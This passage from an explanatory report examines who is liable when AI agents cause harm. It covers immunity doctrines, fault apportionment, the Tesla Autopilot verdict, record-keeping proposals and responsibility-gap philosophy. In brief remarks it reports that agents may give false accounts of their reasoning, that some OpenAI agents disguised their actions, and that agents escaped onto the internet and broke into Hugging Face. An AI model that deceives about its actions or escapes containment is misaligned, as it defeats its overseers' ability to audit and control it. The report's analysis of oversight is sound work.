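Under this test, customers who lost money when Fable 5 disappeared would probably recover nothing, because weighing a security risk against commercial harm is a policy choice. The decision to use an agent to issue fines would probably be protected too. The box-maker would have a better chance of recovering if the agency's own rules required an official to read every notice and none did.

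State law sometimes gives victims more recourse. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system in Michigan wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. The state's supreme court ruled in 2022 that the victims could seek damages for violations of their state constitutional rights, and Michigan settled for $20 million, an average of about $500 per person.

In England, suing a public official for the tort of *misfeasance in public office* requires proof of bad faith. The claimant must show that the official either intended to cause harm, or acted unlawfully while knowing of, or recklessly indifferent to, both the illegality and the probable harm. Depositors who lost their savings when the bank BCCI collapsed in 1991 sued the Bank of England, which had supervised it, for this tort. The House of Lords set out the test in *Three Rivers* and allowed the case to go to trial. The claimants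 abandoned it on the 256th day of the trial.

Robodebt's victims did better with the same tort, which Australia also recognises, but they had evidence from a public inquiry, which few claimants can expect. After the Royal Commission exposed what officials knew, the victims alleged misfeasance and tried to reopen their settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

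In the European Union, a person can claim compensation from a member state that breaks EU law. Under *Brasserie du Pêcheur* (1996), the rule must have been meant to give rights to individuals, the breach must be sufficiently serious, and it must have directly caused the loss. The first condition is hard to meet for anyone who blames a regulator for not stopping a dangerous agent. In *Paul* (2004), German depositors sued over poor supervision of their failed bank, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the banking directives did not give them a right to compensation. Anyone suing an AI regulator would have to show that the AI Act differs from those directives on this point, and no court has settled whether it does.

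Defenders of these immunities usually argue that officials who fear lawsuits will be too timid. A regulator that could be sued for every model it stopped and every model it allowed might do nothing. This argument is good when officials must make difficult judgements about risk, but much weaker when an agency takes money from people based on a calculation that nobody has checked.

### When decisions are fast, secret or made by an agent

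The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. So no court decided whether the department had the power it claimed, and the department could send a similar letter again. American judges can sometimes hear a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and always ends too soon for a ruling. But somebody has to keep the case going, and a small company has little reason to pay for that once its software works again.

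Conner proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict models. The power would come with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. This seems better than the present arrangement, though officials would have less freedom to improvise. An emergency order could expire after, say, two weeks unless the government defended it before a judge, who could hear the most sensitive evidence in private. That would allow quick action and still produce a ruling.

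Secrecy weakens every other check, because nobody can challenge a rule they haven't seen. In freedom of information cases, an American court can make the government describe each document it withholds, and can inspect the documents itself. This is how Protect Democracy learned that a seven-page framework existed, but almost three months after asking, it still didn't know what the framework required.

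Judicial review becomes harder in a different way if an agent makes the decision. Judges test a decision partly by reading the reasons for it, and Reed and colleagues warn that an agent may give a plausible but false account of its reasoning. An agency could give careful reasons for each of the box-maker's forty fines without explaining what the agent had done. A judge would have to examine the records the agent used and the tests the agency ran before relying on the agent.

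Courts may also disagree about whether the agent has made a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his debt if he paid by a certain date. He paid, and the tax office then said the letter was a mistake. The Federal Court held by two to one that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The same reasoning could help the box-maker, whose fines might be void because no official had decided to impose them. But if the agency's agent cancelled the fines by mistake, the agency could use *Pintarich* to argue that it had never decided to cancel them.

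## How is responsibility divided when several parties contributed?

When an AI agent harms somebody, each party can usually name another whose mistake helped to cause it. In a 1980 article about public officials, the political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands*. So many people contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they had contributed, what they knew, and whether they could have acted otherwise. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that can punish people for things they could not have known, and he rejected blaming the organisation as a whole because that excuses everyone in it.

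The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in 1996 and listed it as the first of four barriers to accountability. The second is treating *bugs* as inevitable, so that nobody has to answer for them. The third is using the computer as a *scapegoat*, as Air Canada did with its chatbot. The fourth is *ownership without liability*, in which software companies claim all the rights of an owner but disclaim the risks in their contracts. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, several of whom died. The software had errors, but the manufacturer had also left out mechanical safety devices used in earlier models, tested the machine poorly and responded slowly to complaints.

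All four barriers apply to agents. People now talk about a model's "hallucinations" much as they used to talk about bugs. The contract that limits the shop's claim to €480 is an example of ownership without liability.

Blame, unlike compensation, has no fixed total. If a designer and a deployer could each have prevented a disaster with ten minutes' work, both may deserve full blame, and neither deserves less because the other was careless too. Compensation has to add up to the victim's loss, so a court that wants to divide it must decide how much each party owes.

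### Who pays when one party is bankrupt

Under *comparative fault*, a court assigns each party a percentage of the fault. An American jury typically considers how careless each party was, including whether it knew of the risk, and how closely its conduct was connected to the harm. The victim can be assigned a percentage too. If the box-maker ignored an obviously mistaken order and was 10% at fault, it would lose 10% of its compensation. Some states give nothing to a victim who was mostly to blame, and a few still give nothing to a victim who was even slightly at fault.

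Suppose an AI agent causes a blameless victim to lose $1 million. The jury finds the user 20% at fault, the deployer 50% and the designer 30%, but the deployer is insolvent. Under *several liability*, each party owes only its own share, so the victim cannot recover the deployer's $500,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the whole sum from any liable party. Some places then reallocate an insolvent party's share among the others in proportion to their fault, which here adds $200,000 to what the user owes and $300,000 to what the designer owes.

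| Rule | User pays | Deployer pays | Designer pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $200,000 | $0 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Joint and several, with the missing share reallocated | $400,000 | $0 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several, where the designer pays first and recovers only the user's own share | $200,000 | $0 | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |

The designer in the last row recovers $200,000 through *contribution*, a claim by a party that has paid more than its share against one that has paid less. *Indemnity* shifts the whole cost to another party, usually under a contract. If the deployer had promised to reimburse the designer for any claim, and had any money left, the designer could have recovered everything it paid. Neither contribution nor indemnity reduces what the victim can claim.

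Several liability seems fair to the designer, who was less than a third at fault, but it leaves the victim, who did nothing wrong, to bear the missing $500,000. The argument for joint liability is weaker against a private user who was slightly careless and might lose her house because a start-up went bankrupt. Texas addresses this by generally limiting joint liability to defendants who were more than half at fault. No defendant in this example was, so the victim would still receive only half the damages.

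European law is more favorable to victims. Under the new product liability directive, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the woman whose agent deleted her photographs could claim her whole recoverable loss from either the agent's seller or the supplier of a defective model. The two companies would then settle between themselves how much each pays.

When a criminal disappears, victims can't collect his share of the damages, just as they can't when a company goes bankrupt. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* on apportionment, published in 2000, addresses this with an exception. If a party is liable because it failed to protect someone from a particular intentional wrong, it must also cover the wrongdoer's share. A landlord who carelessly leaves a lock broken cannot pay less because the burglar was more to blame. By the same reasoning, a company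 that hosts agents and carelessly ignores reports of a fraudster could owe the victims the full damages, and would have to pursue the fraudster for his share.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Courts have rarely divided a loss between the user of an AI agent and its maker. The clearest precedent concerns a car that could steer itself and control its speed but still required its driver to pay attention.

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

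McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the pretrial evidence against him. He had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet and knew he was responsible for stopping at signs. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's 45 mph limit for such roads. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard had warned him that the cruise control would not brake.

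The evidence against Tesla was also substantial. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but neither sounded an alarm nor braked. The owner's manual said that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", or penalties for inattention, from the system. He often responded by pulling over, putting the car into park and back into drive, and continuing to use Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

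McGee believed that the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Tesla had claimed in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", but there was no evidence that McGee had seen it. He had probably watched online videos about the car, including one of drivers with their hands off the wheel.

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled a separate case with the victims, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Florida lets a jury assign fault to someone who is not a defendant, and since 2006 it has mostly used several liability, under which each party owes only its own share. Tesla therefore owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation. Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019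 autopilot crash* (2025) notes that McGee will not pay his share of about $86 million. The victims receive from him only what he paid in the settlement.

The jury also awarded $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. These applied to Tesla alone, and its 33% share of responsibility did not reduce them. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million in total, although the jury thought it half as responsible as the driver.

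Tesla (2025) asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. It also argued that some drivers will always take more risks because a safety feature protects them, and that punishing the maker for this would discourage such features. Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

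Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. Tesla has argued that the Constitution limits them to the amount of the compensation, about $43 million. The appeal appears to be pending.

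Business groups also support Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists the three features the victims said were missing: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber says these were not customary in 2019. It adds that a car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake when there is no hazard, and the car behind may hit it.

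That argument works well for braking but less well for the other two features. The cruise control already limited the car's speed away from highways, which suggests the car could detect what sort of road it was on. The victims' difficulty is proving causation. Their own experts accepted that McGee could have reached for his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and that blocking Autopilot would not have stopped him from accelerating. The jury had to decide whether he would have looked away for so long if he had not trusted the car, and no record could prove that either way.

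The 23 strikeouts are the part of the case most relevant to makers of agents. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can often see that a customer approves every request within a second or has switched off each safeguard in turn. With such records, the company will find it harder to claim that it did not expect the customer's carelessness.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. The term refers to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. In her account, blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected.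 Much of the public discussion blamed the pilots, although automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, which they suddenly had to do.

A self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but its software repeatedly changed how it classified her. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. American accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety planning and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

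Vasquez and McGee were both partly to blame. McGee fits Elish's description less well than Vasquez does, because he was pressing the accelerator and could have stopped the car at any time before the last few seconds. Calling every operator a crumple zone would excuse people who ignored a job they were able to do. The idea is more useful as a test of whether the job was possible. The employee with 600 orders to approve in a day could not have checked them properly, but her name would be on the approval for the order that ruined the box-maker.

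### How people divide blame in experiments

Juries are made up of ordinary people, so it matters whether ordinary people divide blame predictably. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described to participants crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in charge and the other could override it, and either could be a human or a machine. When the first driver was on a safe course and the second wrongly took over, only the second had made a mistake, and participants blamed that driver whether it was a human or a machine. When the first driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, both had made mistakes. In those cases, if one driver was a human and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less.

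Awad and colleagues concluded that leaving safety standards to juries might let carmakers off too lightly. The jury in the Tesla case assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, which fits their prediction, but one verdict cannot show a bias, since McGee may have been twice as much at fault. The jury also punished Tesla heavily after hearing weeks of evidence about the company, whereas the study's participants read only short descriptions.

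People sometimes assign part of the blame to machines. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked participants about a driver whose car had a warning system. Participants held an AI system partly responsible alongside the driver, but not a purely mechanical one, although they regarded both as tools. Blame assigned to the AI system does not help a victim get compensation, because the system has no money. A court should therefore probably ask jurors to divide all of the fault among people and companies.

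Self-interest also affects how people divide responsibility. Dong and Bocian (2024) found that people attribute moral responsibility to an AI system for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. A user's sincere account of how his agent went wrong is therefore poor evidence of who was at fault.

These studies used written stories about imaginary events, mostly involving cars or simple advisers. People may react differently when an agent works overnight, because the user is not present for the harmful step and has no last chance to prevent it.

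### Records that a court would need

The Tesla case nearly went to trial without its best evidence. Within moments of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected, and it marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla then told the victims' lawyers for years that it did not have the data. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for the victims recovered the car's copy in 2024 and found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later said the data had been on its servers all along.

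Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy". Before the trial, Judge Bloom did not find enough evidence that the failure was deliberate, but she ordered Tesla to pay the cost of the recovery. Electrek reports that in October 2025 she sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

The snapshot showed that the car detected the Tahoe from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, which at 62 mph is 1.9 and 1.3 seconds of travel. The victims' lawyers used the data to show that the car had detected the danger and given no warning, while Tesla used it to argue that an attentive driver would have had time to react. Good records establish what happened, but a jury still has to decide how much each failure matters.

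To divide the blame for an agent's action, a court would need at least a log of the instructions the agent received, the pages and messages it read, the commands it sent and the results. The software around the agent should write this log, not the agent itself, because an agent may disguise its actions, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

The court would also need to know who authorised what. A log entry showing that an employee approved an order is not enough, and may even lead to her being blamed for a failure she had little control over. A fair record would include what the screen showed her, how long she had and how many other requests she handled that hour. It should also include who set the spending limit, who changed it and which version of the model was running.

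Finally, outsiders must be able to connect an agent to its *principal*, the person or company on whose behalf it acts. The box-maker can see that an order came from an agent, but perhaps not whose. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed *agent identifiers* for this purpose, along with activity logs and real-time monitoring. The box-maker could use an identifier to find out which company runs the agent and where to complain. Identifiers would have to be hard to forge, because otherwise a swindler could use the identifier of a well-known retailer.

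### Two proposals for tracing responsibility

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that agents should produce records from which a court or company could calculate each party's share of responsibility. *Provenance* here means a traceable history of how an outcome came about. They say it must measure how much each party contributed to causing the outcome, tie that contribution to verified records of what the agent did and what the party could have known, and be available while the agent is running, so that someone can stop the agent before the harm is irreversible.

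They define a party's causal contribution as a difference between two probabilities:

contribution = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, with that party's relevant decisions removed or neutralised)

A party is responsible only if a reasonably informed actor in its position would have foreseen the harm. Parties that meet this condition share responsibility in proportion to their contributions. The remainder falls on institutions that could have closed this gap in responsibility, for example through standards, monitoring or a compensation scheme, but did not.

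Suppose investigators rerun the purchasing agent many times under the conditions in which it ordered 400,000 boxes, and the mistaken order goes through in 80% of runs. Adding the spending limit that the designer left out lowers this to 20%, so the designer's contribution is 0.6. Properly labelling the stock file, which was the shop's job, lowers it from 80% to 60%, so the shop's contribution is 0.2. If both could have foreseen the mistake and no share is left for institutions, the designer bears three-quarters of the responsibility and the shop one-quarter.

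The formula works poorly when either of two failures would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose two companies' agents separately leak the same password to a thief. Removing either leak alone leaves the theft just as likely, so each company's contribution is zero and neither is responsible under the formula. The same problem arises in legal cases where two fires merge and burn down a house, and courts have commonly held that either fire-setter can be liable. Hu and colleagues also treat foreseeability as a yes-or-no condition, so a designer who ignored ten warnings is treated the same as one who ought to have guessed, though a jury would rightly distinguish them.

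Hu and colleagues call the contribution a "theoretical anchor" that nobody can observe directly, and suggest estimating it from logs, permissions and reruns. The estimate would be useful evidence for an expert witness to present, but treating it as the verdict would be a mistake. Somebody still has to decide which conduct counts as the "relevant decisions" and what a careful alternative would have looked like, and the parties will dispute both.

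*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) leaves the decision about responsibility to the court and organises the evidence for that decision. In its hypothetical example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates several more agents, the ScraperBots, which copy huge amounts of protected material. The user gave a lawful and general instruction, and the developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool with many legitimate uses.

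Mukherjee and Chang suggest examining three features of the agent in place of what a court would ask about a person: how it pursued its goal (for intent), how it predicted consequences (for foresight), and its safety design (for care). A graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved then lets the court trace a harmful step back to the human choices that shaped it. They insist that treating the agent this way is a fiction used to find the people behind it, and does not make it a legal person.

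The safety design is the most convincing of the three. If CreatorBot had no check on copying protected material, somebody decided to release it that way, and the court can ask who and why. Using an agent's relentless pursuit of a goal as a stand-in for intent is riskier, because its training may have rewarded persistence. That is evidence about the designer, but it is little evidence about a user who only wanted a report, and a court should not convict or punish the user on that basis.

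### Chains of agents from different companies

CreatorBot made its own helpers, but agents increasingly hand parts of a job to agents that other companies built, using shared protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent. Suppose the shop's agent has to order 4,000 boxes and passes the order to a purchasing service run by a second company. That service's agent passes it to a third company's agent, which orders from packaging suppliers in packs of a hundred. The third agent reads 4,000 as the number of packs and orders 400,000 boxes. Each agent followed its documentation, and each company can produce a log showing no error in its own step, because the mistake happened in the handoff between the second and third companies' agents.

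In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan explains why existing law is hard to apply to such chains of agents. The rules on defective components assume that a manufacturer chose its parts in advance, but here one agent chose another during the job. An employer's liability for its staff depends on someone having authorised them, but no human picked this combination of agents. Several wrongdoers can be liable together, but the victim must usually show what each contributed, and most systems do not record what passed between the agents. A business may not know which agents worked for it.

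Srinivasan adds that California's AB 316 does not specify which of the companies cannot blame the AI. That seems too pessimistic, because the law denies all of them that defence. But it does not set out how a court should divide the loss among them.

Even a complete log from each company may not be enough. The three logs may use different clocks and different numbers for the same order, and may leave out the wording of messages. One company may delete its records after thirty days, and another may be in a country whose courts will not order disclosure. The EU's new rules can help a victim obtain evidence from a defendant she has identified, but she first has to discover that the third company exists.

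To fix this, Srinivasan would require a record at every handoff, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also have a verifiable identity linked to its developer. Some of the technical groundwork exists. In February 2026, the American standards agency NIST began an initiative on agent standards that covers identity, and the OpenTelemetry project has published common formats for tracing an agent's actions. Srinivasan argues that the law still needs to require the use of such tools.

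She also lists three ways to allocate the loss in a chain: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. Proportional shares alone would work badly without handoff records, because nobody could calculate the proportions. The presumption looks more promising. Unlike the victim, the coordinating agent's developer can refuse to deal with agents that keep no records or have no identifiable owner, and it can demand contracts that let it recover its losses from the other agents' owners. The presumption would be harsh on a small developer whose product called on a large company's faulty agent, so it should be easy to rebut with a good log.

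Courts already have a rule for some of these cases. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired towards a third man, who was hit in the eye and could not prove which of them had shot him. The state's supreme court held each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that he had not caused it. A judge could apply the same rule to two careless companies if their records are missing and it is impossible to tell whose agent caused the harm. The rule offers less to a victim who cannot show that every company in the chain did something wrong, as both hunters had.

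### What the records would cost

Storing text is cheap. An agent that takes 1,000 steps a day, at ten kilobytes a step, fills less than four gigabytes in a year. Saving a half-megabyte screenshot at each step would take fifty times as much space, which matters to a company with a million customers. Making the records useful costs more, because it requires protecting them from tampering, keeping old versions of the model, and paying somebody to read thousands of entries.

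Rerunning an agent to estimate each party's contribution could also be expensive. Measuring a probability to within five percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, can take about 385 runs. With four parties, investigators would need to test the original conditions and four altered versions, which would take more than 1,900 runs. At $2 a run, the total is just under $4,000, a small expense in a dispute over $1 million but far more than the amount at stake in one over a €900 data-recovery bill. Investigators would also need access to the old model and a way to recreate the websites as they were.

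The risk to privacy is harder to reduce. An agent that manages someone's email reads messages from her doctor, her bank and friends who never agreed to it, and a full log would copy them all. An employer could use the log to monitor its staff, and a thief who stole it would have all the messages. European data protection law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it, but a victim who discovers the harm after a year would want the full log to still exist.

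Companies could keep less data without losing the most important evidence. The company running a purchasing agent, for example, might keep records of every payment, permission and handoff for several years, but delete the text of private messages after a few weeks unless someone reports a problem. It could encrypt the sensitive parts and decrypt them only for a court or the user. It should also keep fuller records of high-risk actions than of routine ones, such as recipe searches.

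If each person's agent had a permanent public name, websites could track that person from one shop to the next. An identifier that worked like a car's number plate would be better. Anyone can write down a number plate after an accident, but in most countries a stranger cannot use it to look up the owner's name and address. Similarly, a seller needs to know that an agent belongs to someone who will answer for the order, and needs a way to get that person's name if the bill goes unpaid.

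## Can an agent cause harm for which nobody is responsible?

A complete set of records might show that everybody did their job. Suppose the designer tested the purchasing agent thoroughly, the manufacturer advertised it honestly and the shop set a sensible spending limit, but the agent still ruined the box-maker in a way no one had thought of. The box-maker would feel wronged but might have nobody it could fairly blame. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether such responsibility gaps exist and whether they matter.

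### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, began with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The maker's instructions describe what a machine will do, and so pass control of it to the operator. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is, because nobody expects candles to explode. Matthias thought that this arrangement fails for machines that keep learning in use. His argument has four steps:

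1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between different actions.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine lack this control over some of what it does, because its experience changes its behaviour.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either. (Matthias assumes this without much argument.)
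4. So nobody is responsible for those outcomes.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift's performance would improve over time, but could not have predicted what it would do that morning. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child. Matthias adds that machines that learn by trial and error have to make some errors, so a mistake need not be a manufacturing fault. He does not think society could give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

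Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines a pilotless aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A court would have three possible defendants:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people. They also built it to make choices they had not dictated, and Sparrow compares them to the parents of children who have left home.
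- The commanding officer accepted a risk, as an officer does who orders artillery fire. But the more the weapon really chooses its targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choice.
- The machine could be a defendant only if punishment could make it suffer in a way that people took seriously. Sparrow doubts that any machine ever will.

Matthias wanted society to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow likens autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are not fully under their commanders' control but are too young to answer for what they do. He concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death.

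### Knowing that something will go wrong

The second step of Matthias's argument is the weakest. Nobody could have predicted what the lift would do that morning, but blame, like negligence, rarely depends on predicting the details. If a company sells a robot dog that can change how it runs, for use in homes with small children, it should expect collisions. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, gives the example of a device that works at random. Someone who knows the device is dangerous and chooses to use it is responsible for the harm it does, even though he could neither predict nor control what it would do.

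Matthias partly anticipated this reply. He accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but treated that as a separate matter. He also dismissed statistics, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a particular lift will. Dismissing statistics seems wrong for anything a company sells in large numbers. Suppose tests show that an agent pays the wrong account once in every million tasks, and customers give it ten million tasks a month. The maker cannot know who will lose money, but it should expect about ten victims a month. If a confirmation screen would have protected them, they have good reason to blame the maker.

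However, knowingly releasing something unpredictable is not enough for blame. A surgeon isn't to blame merely for performing an operation that helps most patients but is known to kill a few. Releasing an agent is wrong when the risk is unjustified, which depends on the factors that courts weigh in negligence, the good the agent does, and whether the people at risk had any say. Failing to foresee a particular outcome is a different kind of fault, if it is a fault at all. A designer who isn't to blame for failing to predict how an agent would fail can still be to blame for releasing it untested.

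Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, would likewise blame the manager of a car company who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. They also discuss the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who point out that society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable. But engineers have long-established standards for bridges, while there is still no agreement on what counts as reasonable care for AI. If engineers alone set the standard, they may honestly conclude that none of them did anything wrong.

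Suppose two companies release equally risky agents after equally poor testing, and only one of the agents hurts somebody. The companies were equally careless and differed only in luck, but most people would probably put more blame on the one whose agent caused the harm. Nyholm describes a proposal by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin to avoid this unfairness among owners of self-driving cars. Because all the owners impose the same risk, they would share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance.

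This leaves a much smaller gap than Matthias described. It covers harm of a kind that a careful person would not have expected, from an agent that people had good reason to release. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the harm fell outside this gap because staff had already seen agents escape onto the internet. The gap should shrink as companies publish their failures, since each report makes similar failures foreseeable, although new models may fail in new ways.

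### Humans as supervisors

Nyholm also disputes the idea that these machines act alone. He imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the robbery was the adult's idea, and the adult supervises and is ready to give orders. Nobody would doubt that the adult is responsible. Similarly, a commander sets a military robot's goals and can stop using it, and its engineers can change it if the commander is dissatisfied. Nyholm therefore thinks the difficult question is usually which human is most responsible. He suggests asking who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who broadly understands how it works.

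He concedes that a real gap in responsibility could appear if people lost control of a machine and could neither stop nor update it. The harder cases today are those in which people could have stopped an agent but did not know they needed to. A supervisor who wasn't watching may still be at fault for not watching. This argument is weaker in combat. Sparrow expects weapons to become too fast for a human to approve each attack, so the officer's only real decisions would be where to send the weapon and whether to use it.

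### Is anything missing when nobody is to blame?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates any special gap in responsibility. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument in two cases. If people can trace a harm to a human who deserves blame, there is no gap. If they can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then it is a mistake to demand that someone be blamed, and nothing is missing. When lightning burns down a farmer's barn, for example, the farmer suffers a loss but nobody is to blame for it.

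The box-maker has good reason to call someone guilty only if releasing the agent was wrong, in which case somebody is to blame for the release, as Tigard's first possibility allows. The box-maker's resentment does seem more reasonable than the farmer's would be, because a company chose to build the agent and release it near strangers, whereas nobody makes money from lightning. But that is a complaint about the release. If the release was not wrong, the box-maker may still want money and an explanation.

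On Tigard's view, companies still have to answer questions. *Find the Gap* quotes him as saying that people often hold others to account because "we want to see that the future is better than the past". A company that did nothing wrong can owe the box-maker an explanation of what happened and a promise to fix it.

Some philosophers reject the third step of the original argument, that the machine cannot be blamed. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* notes that writers mean different things by "responsibility". Sparrow is mainly concerned with whether a machine can deserve punishment, while others mean an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. Agents can already produce explanations, but these may be false, so they are poor evidence of responsibility. Even if an agent did deserve blame, that would not excuse the people who released it, just as one robber's guilt does not excuse another.

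### Four gaps with different remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that much of the debate treats several problems as one. They distinguish four.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can fairly blame | A crash that no one person could have predicted or prevented | Giving someone the knowledge and power to prevent harm, and making clear that they will answer for it |
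| Moral accountability | A person who can explain a decision to those it affects | A doctor who cannot explain an AI system's diagnosis to her patient | Systems and training that let users understand their own part in a decision |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to a public forum | A welfare contractor who cannot or will not say why its software failed | Officials, and not only contractors, who understand the system and must answer for it |
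| Active responsibility | People who accept preventing harm as part of their job | A manager who sincerely believes that users' privacy is not her concern | Better professional training, incentives and working culture |

A remedy for one gap in responsibility may do little for another. Explainable software may help people find the cause of an accident afterwards, even if nobody had a chance to prevent it. Compensation can pay a victim's bills even if she never learns what happened, and a rich company may regard it as a business expense.

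Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing organisations and software together for *meaningful human control*. The whole system should respond to the reasons of the people it ought to serve. For each important action, at least one person should understand the system's abilities and limits, know that others may hold them responsible, and be capable of doing the job. The employee with 600 orders to approve does not meet the last condition. Good design can't guarantee that somebody will be to blame, because harm may still happen when the right person does everything properly, but there would at least be someone who could explain it.

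### Choices that nobody should have to answer for

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome when people face tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something important. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will fail one of them, and may suffer guilt and unfair blame whatever she decides. A machine could make the choice without distress, but this would relieve the doctor only if people did not blame her for the machine's decision.

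The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who hand such a decision to a machine are as responsible for the result as if they had made it themselves. Danaher replies that choosing a good decision-maker can be blameless even when the decision turns out badly, as with two parties who agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling. He would allow delegation only if the choice really is tragic, the system is reliable, and there has been open discussion first. He also accepts that companies may use machines to disguise their own decisions, a practice known as *agency laundering*. His example is Facebook, which blamed the complexity of its algorithms after its system let advertisers target anti-Semites.

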